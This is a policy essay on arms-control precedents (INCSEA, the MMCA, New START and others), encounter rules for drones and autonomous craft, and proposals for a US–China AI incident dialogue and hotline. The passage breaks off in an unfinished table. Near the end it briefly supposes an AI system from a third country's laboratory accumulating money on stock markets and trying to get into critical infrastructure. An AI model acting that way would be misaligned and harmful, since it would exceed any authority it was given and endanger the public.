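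INCSEA did not stop deliberate pressure. In 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and two Soviet warships bumped them on orders. Griffiths describes how the admirals discussed the episode frankly at the annual review four months later and sent recommendations to their governments, which agreed the following year on a common interpretation of the law of innocent passage. The safety rules were of little use in the confrontation, but the annual review let officers help settle the dispute that had caused it. The US–China talks have offered the same opportunity for 28 years without a similar result, probably because China's objection to surveillance in its EEZ is much harder to resolve than a disagreement over how ships may cross the territorial sea.

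Russian conduct got worse again after 2014. In April 2016 a Russian attack aircraft passed within an estimated 30 feet of the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. Two months later the two navies reaffirmed INCSEA at a meeting in Naples, as Stars and Stripes (2016) reported. In November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American P-8 over the Black Sea. Delegations met in Washington in July 2019 to discuss the past year's encounters, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

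Sources disagree on how regular the reviews have been. Alberque and colleagues say the parties missed reviews only in 1994, 2004 and 2014, while Moss refers to breaks of several years. On either account, INCSEA has a better record of survival and use than the MMCA. Its effect is more doubtful. In a Wilson Center talk summary, the Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement left US–Soviet tension unchanged and only altered the form of the confrontation. That is a fair description, but a safer form of confrontation was still valuable between two nuclear powers.

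### Seven agreements compared

| Agreement | Scope | Verification | In operation | Breaches | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **INCSEA** | Conduct of US and Soviet, later Russian, ships and aircraft near each other | None; annual review | Since 1972 (54 years) | Repeated close passes and alleged violations | Still in force |
| **US–Soviet launch notification agreement** | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches | None in the text, but satellites can see launches | Since 1988 (38 years) | None reported | Still in force |
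| **US–China cyber-theft pledge** | No state support for stealing trade secrets for commercial gain | None | Since 2015 (11 years on paper) | US accused China of breaking it in 2018 | No formal ending |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Worldwide ban on biological weapons | None | Since 1975 (51 years) | Large secret Soviet programme, among others | Still in force |
| **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty** | Ban on US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001 | 1988–2019 (31 years) | US accused Russia from 2014 | US withdrew |
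| **Open Skies Treaty** | Unarmed observation flights over members' territory | The flights themselves | 2002–2020 for the US (nearly 19 years) | US accused Russia of restricting flights | US left in 2020 and Russia in 2021; other members remain |
| **New START** | Limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Inspections and data exchange | 2011–2026 (15 years) | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

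Judged only by survival, the unverified agreements have done better. All four still exist, at least on paper, while the three verified treaties have ended for the United States and Russia.

This result depends partly on the choice of cases, however. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had inspectors since 1997 and is still in force. So is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which international inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. New START had an expiry date from the beginning and ran for as long as its text allowed, with one extension. In *The End of Arms Control?*, Brooks (2020) had expected it to lapse without a replacement because of mutual mistrust and disagreement over what a successor should cover, neither of which has to do with inspections.

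The INF Treaty is even weaker evidence against verification, because it no longer had on-site inspections when it failed. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors were at work. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, and the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014.

It is fairer to compare agreements that the same two governments held at the same time. Washington and Moscow signed the launch notification agreement on 31 May 1988, and the INF Treaty entered into force the next day. The notices have continued since the treaty ended. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it said it would keep announcing its launches. Alberque and colleagues report that it even notified Washington in November 2024 before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. They infer that both sides still comply now that New START has expired, mainly because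 neither has accused the other of failing to. This evidence is indirect, but a missing notice would be easy to spot because American satellites would detect the launch.

Hostility between the two governments therefore can't explain everything. Russia would have gained nothing by stopping the notices, and it would have raised the chance that someone would mistake a test for an attack. Suspending New START, by contrast, let it show its anger over Ukraine and keep American inspectors off its bases. A webinar of the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, presented the suspension as a sign that Moscow had no interest in better relations, which sounds much like Beijing's reason for suspending the MMCA talks.

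#### An unverified agreement can survive while a party cheats

The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted for 51 years, but for much of that time it did not restrain the Soviet Union. R Street's article notes that Moscow began building an enormous secret programme right after signing. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the convention entered into force. If a round is a year and d is 0.9, cheating had to be discovered within six years for the convention to restrain it. Western governments had suspicions well before 1992, but they lacked proof strong enough to make them abandon the convention, and they had already given up such weapons themselves.

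The cyber-theft pledge is a similar case on a smaller scale. Obama and Xi made it in September 2015, the same month their defence ministries finished the air-to-air rules. Chinese commercial hacking seems to have declined around then, although the decline had begun in 2014. By December 2018 the US Justice Department was accusing China of breaking the pledge. A victim of cyber-theft may learn of it only months later, and then has to show that the thief worked for a government and that the government meant to help a company. A ship's captain reporting an unsafe encounter has none of these problems. The pledge never formally ended, which is a reason not to treat an agreement's survival as strong evidence that it works.

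Detection is also not enough by itself. R Street uses the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of battle fleets, as its example of open exit, because Japan renounced the treaty in 1934 and built without limits. But countries had also cheated while it was in force. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites historians who found that Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and an Italian cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced. The Americans missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from acting on those they knew about.

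The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) charges that Washington generally avoids confronting violators because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty partly supports this, since five years passed between the public accusation and the American withdrawal. A government that expects a long argument after its breach is discovered can treat the argument as extra time, so L in the detection formula should run until the other side acts on the breach.

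### The objection that these agreements ask for very little

Downs and colleagues gave the best-known reason for distrusting records of compliance. They were answering the "managerial school", whose scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, had found that states mostly keep their agreements and that punishment does little to explain why. On the managerial view, most breaches come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, so the remedy is consultation, technical help and openness. Retaliation burdens the state that carries it out, and it may set off further rounds that do more harm than the original breach.

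Downs and colleagues reply with an analogy to school orchestras. A school board member might hear about the same small number of mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and in a neighbouring one, which hasn't. This wouldn't show that rehearsals don't matter, because the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect somebody to break.

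A treaty's compliance record should be judged against its "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one model of a trade agreement, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the agreement gets deeper. Each side starts with a tariff of 100 per cent. Threatening two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

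Much early arms control was shallow by this standard. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons froze land-based launchers at roughly the existing level, at a time when the United States wasn't building any. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the two sides' nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues accept that the INF Treaty and the first START treaty went deeper, and that START cut warheads by 40 per cent. But they doubt that those treaties prove much, because the Soviet system that had built the missiles was disappearing.

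The objection applies directly to the US–China agreements, since they require little beyond meetings and rules that were already in force. On this argument, their survival shows only that the parties chose commitments that were easy to keep. An AI accord that copied the method might last just as long without changing either country's AI programmes.

I'm only partly persuaded, because a shallow agreement can still be valuable. A rule that makes two captains turn the same way may barely change what either would have done and still prevent a collision that would have killed hundreds of people. Downs and colleagues allow for this. They see nothing wrong with shallow agreements, but disagree with people who expect deep ones to work the same way. A shallow agreement may be enough to keep an AI accident from turning into a war, but it won't be enough to slow the development of dangerous systems.

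INCSEA also required a little more of both navies than it appears to. If Lehman was right, they gave up practices they had found useful, even though they faced no formal penalty for continuing them. But each could retaliate in kind at sea within days, so the agreement had some unwritten enforcement.

The managerial school's favourite success suggests a way to make harder commitments easier to keep. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits openness, because a port inspector can see a tank but not a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues credit enforcement, because a port could detain a tanker without the right certificate, costing the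 owner some $20,000 a day. Both explanations seem right, and detention would not have worked without a tank to inspect. The AI equivalent would be to regulate something outsiders can see, such as data centres or chips, instead of what a laboratory does with them. The main difficulty is finding something visible that stays closely connected to the danger.

### Whether light agreements lead to deeper ones

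Downs and colleagues think that cooperation may well begin with agreements that need little enforcement. Advocates of narrow AI accords hope so, and the Cold War seems at first to support them. The Moscow–Washington hotline came in 1963, followed by INCSEA in 1972, the launch notification agreement in 1988 and START in 1991. Alberque and colleagues say that years of carrying out INCSEA gave the parties the confidence to make the 1988 agreement.

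Some narrow US–Soviet agreements came out of negotiations on more ambitious treaties. INCSEA was signed in the same week as the treaty limiting missile defences and the interim agreement on strategic weapons, and some of the period's measures against accidental war had come up in those larger talks. The launch notification agreement was originally part of the START negotiations, and the two sides took it out in May 1988 so that they could finish it sooner. A 1989 agreement on announcing major bomber exercises came about in the same way. If Washington and Beijing never try for anything ambitious on AI, they may find fewer small measures that they can agree on early.

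Sixteen years also separated INCSEA from the launch agreement, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in between. In 1983, despite eleven years of INCSEA reviews, the Soviets had refused to discuss confidence-building measures separately from a final arms treaty, so the change of leadership looks more important than the accumulated trust. Colin Gray, whom the National Institute for Public Policy quotes approvingly, took the extreme position that arms control must fail between hostile states and becomes possible only after they have made peace. INCSEA and the launch notices count against a broad version of this claim, since both have worked between hostile states, but neither limits any weapons.

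Attempts to build on the launch agreement failed. In June 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. A second agreement that December extended notification to many more missiles and to space launches. Talks on implementing both stalled in 2001 over missile defence, money, liability and taxes, and the centre never opened. The simple 24-hour notices under the launch agreement continued throughout. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements endure and that intrusive ones often fail. Their own evidence shows that modesty isn't enough. Under the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct, members agree to little more than launch notices and annual declarations, yet Russia stopped sending notices under the code in 2008, complaining that the United States was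 not complying.

Kühn and Williams propose a more ambitious version of the light approach, which they call behavioural arms control. They define it as informal initiatives to reduce military risk by focusing on actions that can lead to escalation, whereas older treaties counted weapons. It would rely on declarations instead of ratified treaties, cover AI and cyber operations as well as nuclear forces, and include countries beyond the great powers. They think it suits China, which has joined more than a dozen multilateral arms control regimes but avoids bilateral limits on particular weapons. It would also suit Washington, where partisan division has made it very hard to get a treaty through the Senate.

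They acknowledge difficulties. Someone has to decide which behaviour counts as responsible, and so far the United States and its allies have written most of the proposals. China may not be interested at all. They quote a 2023 paper in which Beijing said that preventing crises should come before managing them, and they read this as an objection to American naval operations near China. Alberque and colleagues argue that Beijing still prefers to increase risk because it is confident it can control escalation. If so, Beijing is playing the pressure game, and making an agreement informal won't help.

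Kühn and Williams insist that the initiatives must bring real constraints, and they hope that informal steps will serve as a bridge until formal limits become possible again. Their best precedent is the pledges Washington and Moscow each made at the end of the Cold War to withdraw and dismantle large numbers of short-range nuclear weapons. These pledges were informal and unverified, yet they went much further than any encounter agreement. But both governments made them while the Soviet Union was falling apart, when they badly wanted the weapons under control. American officials have since accused Russia of not keeping its promises, and without inspections outsiders can't tell how many of the weapons it kept.

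## Extending the encounter rules to uncrewed and autonomous craft

Extending the existing encounter rules to drones and robot boats would be the shortest step toward an accord about AI. An uncrewed craft may be piloted remotely, steer itself or switch between the two, and outsiders cannot inspect its software. But a nearby captain can see how close it comes and whether it gives way, just as with a crewed ship. The United States and China already have to deal with such craft, since drones fly a good share of American reconnaissance missions over the South China Sea.

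### What changes when nobody is aboard

On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, in international airspace over the Black Sea. The fighter also hit the drone, which crashed. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, points out that these actions would have violated INCSEA if the drone had carried a crew.

Closing that gap might not have saved the drone. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, also wrote CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), which concludes that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented the collision, because nothing stops a state from breaking them. The Russian pilot's manoeuvres look like a move in the pressure game, in which a government can take more risks with the other side's aircraft if it has no crew, because a collision is less likely to kill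 anyone.

A state also has less reason to fear retaliation for shooting down a drone than for shooting down a crewed aircraft. In an experiment described in *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing the same group of American planners. A fictional enemy had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed aircraft whose four crew members had died. None of the drone teams launched an attack or tried to recover the wreckage. All the other teams planned airstrikes, and most sent troops to recover the bodies.

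Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones can make a crisis more stable. They may also make incidents more common, because a pilot who expects a diplomatic protest instead of an airstrike has less reason to keep his distance. Unsafe encounters could then become more frequent even as the danger of war fell, so anyone testing an agreement's effect would have to count encounters that endangered people separately from those that endangered only equipment.

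The existing rules deal with accidents mainly by getting two crews to talk. A drone may have no radio that works on the usual frequencies. Its operator sees only what the sensors and the control link provide, and if the link fails, the drone does whatever its programmers chose for that case. A pilot who sees the drone turn towards him can't tell whether someone ordered the turn, the software initiated it or something broke.

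In CNAS's 2021 paper on AI and stability, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre write that human crews can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". The autonomous systems they had in mind would follow their programming even when it no longer made sense. Newer AI models handle broad instructions far better than those of 2021, but a foreign captain still doesn't know what instructions the craft is following or how it will interpret them.

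That uncertainty can even invite provocation. According to the 2024 CNAS report, one side might deliberately provoke an uncrewed craft to learn from its reaction how it is programmed or how its remote pilot was trained. Rules that reduce misunderstanding would not prevent this, because the provocation is intentional.

### The idea of an autonomous incidents agreement

Horowitz and Scharre drew on INCSEA when they proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in the 2021 paper. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had already used INCSEA as his example in February 2020, when he called for US–China confidence-building measures that would include military AI.

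Their other, much older model was maritime prize law, which developed between the twelfth and nineteenth centuries. It governed which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how ships identified themselves, and what happened to captured cargo and crews. States needed these rules because warships and privateers were out of contact for long periods and had to act on their own, much as autonomous craft would.

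The two authors wanted self-enforcing rules, which would hurt whichever side broke them. The ban on refusing to take prisoners works this way, because an army that kills men who surrender gives enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the death. For autonomous craft, the authors suggested that each country could declare that its armed systems would never fire first but would fire back. If both sides adopted this policy, neither would have a reason to shoot. But the arrangement would depend on the software recognising an attack correctly, since a false alarm could make a craft fire first.

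In the First World War, submarine commanders who followed prize law had to surface, where their targets might sink them. The incentive to ignore the rules was too strong, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A rule for drones could fail in the same way if following it made them easy to destroy.

The 2021 paper only outlined the agreement. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* says the organisation, which funds charitable work, gave CNAS $100,000 to develop the idea and helped arrange another $100,000 from a different fund for a workshop. CNAS held the workshop in Washington in 2023, just after the Pentagon announced its Replicator initiative to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Shugart's full report followed in March 2024.

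He considered a ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and did not propose one. Some missiles and loitering munitions already choose their targets, and both militaries expect the other to jam their communications in a war, so they want craft that can keep operating without a link. His rules cover all uncrewed craft, whether remotely piloted or autonomous. The difference is mostly in software, which a rival can't verify from a distance.

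### What the 2024 report proposed

Shugart relied as far as possible on things each side could check with its own eyes and sensors, but his main measures differ a good deal in how far they can be checked this way.

| Measure | What each side would do | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| **Amend the US–China memoranda** | Apply the encounter rules to uncrewed craft | How a craft moves and behaves, but not who or what is steering it |
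| **Standard signals** | Use agreed radio frequencies, lights, markings and position broadcasts | Nearly everything, by sight or by comparing broadcasts with radar |
| **Loss-of-control indicator** | Warn others that a craft is no longer under effective control | Whether a warning went out, but not whether it was true |
| **Exclusion zones for armed craft** | Send only unarmed uncrewed craft into announced areas | Position and visible weapons, but not hidden weapons or the full number of craft |
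| **No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft** | Keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines | Very little |

Amending the memoranda seems the easiest measure. The Rules of Behavior memorandum appears to omit uncrewed warships by accident, because it borrows definitions that Founders Pledge traces to CUES and Article 29 of the Law of the Sea convention. Under Article 29, a warship must have a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline. An uncrewed vessel therefore arguably gets none of the memorandum's protection, including the understanding that neither side will board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. CUES has the same gap for vessels, although it covers uncrewed aircraft.

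The memorandum would need new advice on interference as well as a new definition. It advises captains not to shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its crew, but Shugart notes that it offers no equivalent advice about blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link, and he would add it. Interference that is a nuisance to an experienced crew may cut a remotely piloted craft off from its pilot. This addition would restrict both militaries more than the rest of the amendment, because jamming is a standard way to put pressure on an opponent. The Star's *US and China hold ‘candid’ maritime military safety talks in Hawaii* (2026) reports that on the day the May 2026 talks began, China's military said it had used electronic interference in an encounter.

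In 2014, negotiators could borrow finished rules from the collision regulations, but those regulations are not ready for uncrewed vessels. They require a lookout and assume that a ship has a master on board. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency responsible for them, planned voluntary guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and mandatory rules for 2028. Under Shugart's minimal option, Washington and Beijing would extend their memoranda to uncrewed craft, follow the existing guidance as far as practicable and wait for the revisions, which means they would be agreeing to rules that were partly unwritten.

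#### Signals

Standard signals are the measure that best fits the head-on game, because both sides gain if a captain can identify a drone and contact its operator. They are also easy to check, because anyone who compares a vessel's broadcast position with radar can see whether it is false.

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre had considered going further and marking craft to show how autonomous they were, but they recognised that such markings would be hard to trust. A fighter pilot who tips his wing to show his missiles sends a believable signal because the other side can see them, whereas a painted mark or coloured light proves nothing about software. A craft may also change its mode of operation during a single trip. The 2024 CNAS report lists the choice between remote control and autonomy among the things that rivals probably can't verify.

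A warning that a craft has "gone rogue" raises a similar problem of trust. Ships already use a comparable signal when they lose their steering or engines, hoisting two black balls so that other captains know to keep clear. Few captains would have a reason to lie about this, but a government operating a drone might have several reasons to mislead others. It could announce a loss of control to excuse an approach it had ordered, or stay silent to hide that jamming had worked or that the craft was now easy to capture.

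The drone might also be unable to send the warning. If its radio has failed, its owner would have to contact the other side through another channel, such as the defence telephone link, which has a poor record of use. Losing radio contact also doesn't always mean losing control, because an autonomous craft may be designed to work without it. The two sides would need to agree on when a craft counts as out of control for the signal to be useful. Even so, the measure could be valuable in a real accident, when the owner wants the other side to know that nobody ordered the craft's actions.

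#### Zones and nuclear weapons

The 2021 proposal for off-limits areas listed other countries' EEZs and the airspace above them among the places that countries might close to autonomous military systems. A ban on autonomous craft there would have given China part of what it wants in the dispute over the waters off its coast. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that governments might see such a restriction as damaging to their territorial claims or to freedom of navigation.

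Shugart's version is narrower because unarmed drones could still fly through a zone, which would let American surveillance continue. He doubted the two countries would ever agree on permanent zones, and suggested that either or both militaries could announce temporary ones when tension rose. Observers could often see weapons under a drone's wings, but small craft are hard to count, and some have designs that make them hard to detect. It can also be unclear who owns a craft, because several countries may operate the same model and contractors may run craft for a navy. Saildrone, an American company, has operated uncrewed vessels for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf.

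The nuclear promise is the only one that Shugart would make permanent. Either side could suspend the other measures at any time and for as long as it needed. The nuclear promise is also the hardest to check, and Shugart lists the presence of nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft among the things that rivals can't readily verify. One expert told CNAS that the promise might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether a particular ship, submarine or aircraft carries nuclear weapons.

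The promise could still last if each government wanted to keep it for its own reasons. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then in charge of America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said he expected the new B-21 bomber to have a crew and liked having a person involved, especially for nuclear missions. Incentives could change if a government came to doubt that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a country confident that it can strike back has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. By that reasoning, China's larger arsenal might make the promise easier for Beijing to keep.

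### How experts tested the proposals

The 2023 workshop included current and former American policymakers, serving and retired senior officers, diplomatic specialists, academics and people from leading AI companies. Founders Pledge lists no Chinese participants, although some attendees had recently taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts. Shugart and Scharre led a discussion of the draft report, and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution then ran a crisis exercise.

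The exercise was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands, and the United States had sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides had deployed large numbers of uncrewed craft. The organisers divided the participants into groups and varied which confidence-building measures the two countries had adopted before the crisis. Each group worked out how events might unfold.

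The exercise made Shugart less hopeful that the measures would help in a severe crisis. He concluded that one or both governments might set them aside, because uncrewed craft would be too useful for applying pressure without killing anyone. He calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. A government that wanted to show resolve could shoot down a drone instead of a crewed aircraft, and a rule protecting drones would remove that milder option. He expects the measures to be more useful in normal times, when they might prevent the accident that starts a crisis.

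This may be too pessimistic about rules in a confrontation, since a rule can limit how two sides fight even after it fails to stop them from fighting. India and China had agreements limiting their forces along their disputed frontier, but deadly clashes still broke out in 2020. The soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, and the 2024 CNAS report says the agreements may have kept the number of deaths down. The report adds that some Indians believe both armies now regularly violate the agreements, so the benefit may not last.

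#### Whether the United States should go first

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the participants thought the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused to or later cheated. Shugart gave three reasons. The Americans would probably program their craft this way anyway, so they would give up little. A public declaration would put pressure on Beijing and let Washington set the terms of the debate. And accidents become less likely when even one side is predictable, just as a careful driver has fewer crashes even when others drive badly.

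He also warned that going first might make China more suspicious. The 2024 report says that early adopters can label countries that stay out as "rogues". That attracts the Americans, but Beijing would have good reason to see such a campaign as aimed at it. Shugart would include a right to suspend the declaration at any time, to limit the risk that Washington would bind itself alone. But a promise that is easy to suspend may do little to reassure the Chinese.

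Predictability helps prevent accidents, as it does in driving, but it can be a weakness against deliberate pressure. If the United States declared that its drones would always turn away when another aircraft came within 500 feet, a Chinese pilot could make a drone leave by flying that close. A sensible declaration would therefore commit American craft to signals and safe conduct in general terms, without disclosing the details of their avoidance software.

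#### What role-play can show

A few dozen experts in Washington can find a missing definition or a signal that nobody could send, and Founders Pledge says the exercise revealed several areas for improvement. They are much less able to predict whether Beijing would keep a promise in a crisis. No Chinese participants were listed, so American or allied players presumably had to guess at any Chinese decisions in the exercise. If they believed that China breaks agreements under pressure, they would probably have made it do so in the exercise.

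A War on the Rocks article describes a Taiwan wargame designed to make a mostly US-based group think like China's leaders and war planners. About half of the players had expertise in the Chinese military or the Communist Party. They could use that expertise to reproduce the arguments in Chinese doctrine, but probably not the private instructions or personal rivalries that might decide what a real commander did.

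Lin-Greenberg's games have a related limit. His teams responded to a fixed script, without a live opponent, and seven teams are too few for statistical analysis. All of them played Americans, so the results don't directly show how Chinese officers would react to losing a drone. But he changed only one fact between the two sets of games, which makes it easier to see what caused the difference. He warns that wargames can't predict how a real crisis will develop, and recommends combining them with other evidence, such as past operations.

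It would be more useful for Chinese and American officers to play the same scenario together, even unofficially. They might not reveal their real plans, but they could at least discover whether a flashing light or a radio message meant the same thing to both sides.

### Developments since the report

A month after CNAS published the report, the Western Pacific Naval Symposium met in Qingdao. The Australian Naval Institute reports that the navies voted to adopt the latest version of CUES and discussed forming a working group to research uncrewed systems. The proposed group suggests that the new version had not settled how to handle these systems. On 1 May 2024, Shugart still described CUES as excluding uncrewed vessels.

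The two governments do not appear to have amended their memoranda either. In April 2025, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) said that month's MMCA talks aimed to reduce unsafe actions by China's navy and air force, a complaint about the conduct of Chinese crews. The delegations reviewed typical encounters in November 2025, and some may have involved drones, but the Chinese summary carried by CGTN (2025) does not identify the encounters. Neither Xinhua nor China Military Online mentioned uncrewed craft or an amendment after the November 2026 session in Shanghai. The details of the talks are confidential, so officials may have raised the subject without disclosing it.

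Beijing does not seem to have answered Shugart's proposals in public, but its general attitude to verification suggests what it might object to. The 2024 CNAS report describes a Chinese belief that inspections favour the stronger side, and that Washington misused them to gain an opening into Soviet society. China also tends to want trust before verification, whereas Western governments hope that verification will create trust. Shugart's proposals avoid much of this difficulty because they rely on lights, broadcasts and visible movements, so neither side would have to admit an inspector.

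China also prefers multilateral verification to bilateral arrangements, so the naval symposium may be a better place to start than the MMCA. Among the existing rules, the multilateral CUES came before the bilateral memorandum, although countries took many years to agree on CUES.

Navies are already using uncrewed craft without waiting for rules to cover them. Uncrewed systems played an active part in the 2026 RIMPAC exercise, the world's largest naval drills, in which forces from 30 countries joined the American military (Dominguez, 2026, *What does deeper tech integration during US-led Rimpac mean for China?*). The United States and China could next discuss these craft at the 2027 MMCA working groups, but the Chinese statements do not list the topics for those meetings.

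## Designing an AI incident dialogue on the maritime model

Maritime rules about distances and lights depend on a captain being able to see the other vessel, even an uncrewed boat whose operator is unknown. They are useless when an AI agent breaks into computer networks, because there is no vessel to see and the people who find the damage may not know which country the agent came from. Regular talks and an agreed way to contact the other side might still help, and several proposals would borrow those parts of the maritime arrangements.

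The most direct borrowing is Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published in September 2026. They want a standing dialogue that would:

- agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
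- set up procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
- consult after an incident and review what happened.

At sea, several arrangements share this work. CUES supplies the vocabulary, the defence telephone link carries urgent calls, and the MMCA delegations review incidents.

Godek and Elmgren conclude from the MMCA and similar mechanisms that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something practical or strategic out of them. The maritime record only partly supports this. The talks restarted after every suspension, but regular meetings on a narrow subject did not stop China from suspending them in 2022 over Taiwan. China also saw the scope as broader than the United States did. It kept trying to discuss American surveillance, and an argument over the agenda probably caused the failed session of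 December 2020. American export controls on advanced chips could easily become a similar distraction in an AI dialogue.

The two governments would set up subgroups in phases, and a coordinating group would oversee them. Appointed representatives would lead the coordinating group, as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a cabinet-level forum the two countries held from 2009 to 2016. The subgroups would cover military and civilian matters and include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defence channels such as the MMCA would handle military AI in the physical world, including drones.

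Others would divide the work differently. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested a separate official dialogue on military AI. NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy committee, recommended high-level channels for maritime, space, cyber and AI incidents. Any division will leave some cases that are hard to assign, such as an AI agent that disables a naval base's computers.

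Senior leadership departs from the MMCA model, in which a colonel can lead a working group. It makes sense because an AI incident may involve half a dozen agencies, but meetings between senior officials are also more tempting to cancel. After the 2001 collision, the maritime talks resumed well before the higher-level ones. The AI subgroups should therefore be free to meet even when the coordinating group can't.

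Participants in an AI incident dialogue would need to meet often. The MMCA's working groups now meet twice a year and its senior delegations once. A six-month wait is tolerable for reviewing a close pass between two ships, but by then an AI company may have replaced the model that caused an incident.

The two governments would define an incident themselves. After the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, Elmgren and his colleague Clarissa Koh had suggested a definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. It covers a single event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes gradual problems, such as a model that slowly becomes less accurate.

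Most near misses would not count either, although SIPRI's definition of a naval incident includes them. Excluding them makes sense for an alarm, since officials would soon ignore one that went off every week. The regular meetings should use a lower threshold. American and Chinese forces have had one fatal collision and hundreds of near misses, so delegations that discussed only collisions would have had almost nothing to talk about.

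### Hotline proposals

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes either a new hotline for AI or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. One model is the 1963 hotline between Moscow and Washington. Before it existed, the Soviet embassy gave urgent telegrams to a messenger, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled praying that the man would not stop on the way. The other model is a 1971 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union would tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons.

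He gives two examples of when the line might be useful. In the first, an American drone in the South China Sea loses contact with its swarm, and the Pentagon wants Beijing to know that nobody ordered its actions. In the second, China learns that an AI system from a third country's leading laboratory is accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China might have only minutes to work with Washington to stop it. The MMCA has no equivalent of the second case, which would be a dangerous craft belonging to neither side.

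Ruhl's agreement could also require each side to announce major training runs and new military AI systems. When he wrote, a US executive order required companies to report large training runs to the US government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Announcing training runs to Beijing would go well beyond handling incidents.

Getting people to answer is harder. Ruhl cites one apparent success in 2020, when General Mark Milley reportedly used the defence link to assure his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning a surprise attack. But Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recounts in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the Chinese military did not connect Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin when he tried to call during the 2023 spy-balloon incident. Kimmel expects that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

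Elmgren and Koh add practical reasons for building a separate channel. Calls on the defence link need 48 hours' notice, and the people on existing lines lack the expertise to interpret technical messages. The two governments also have no shared procedures for AI incidents. Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel that carries technical facts and leaves out blame and intelligence. They would house it in civilian agencies because they expect military ones to be more exposed to political disputes.

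Placing the channel under a civilian body may not protect it much. When China suspended military talks in 2022, it also suspended talks on climate change and law enforcement. Elmgren and Koh's recommendation that officials use the channel routinely between emergencies seems more valuable. American defence officials tried to use the telephone link this way in 2013, without lasting success, but those calls were between senior people. Duty officers who regularly exchange test messages and minor technical reports have less to lose by answering than senior officials do.

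### Who would attend, and who would answer

Whoever receives an urgent message about AI must understand it and have the authority to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution with both the expertise and the authority, a problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap". The MMCA talks don't have this problem because the delegates come from organisations that operate the ships and aircraft and can give their crews new orders. According to the South China Morning Post, the delegates in Qingdao in November 2024 came from US Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, Pacific Air Forces and the Chinese navy and air force.

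For AI, many more bodies have a claim to attend:

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
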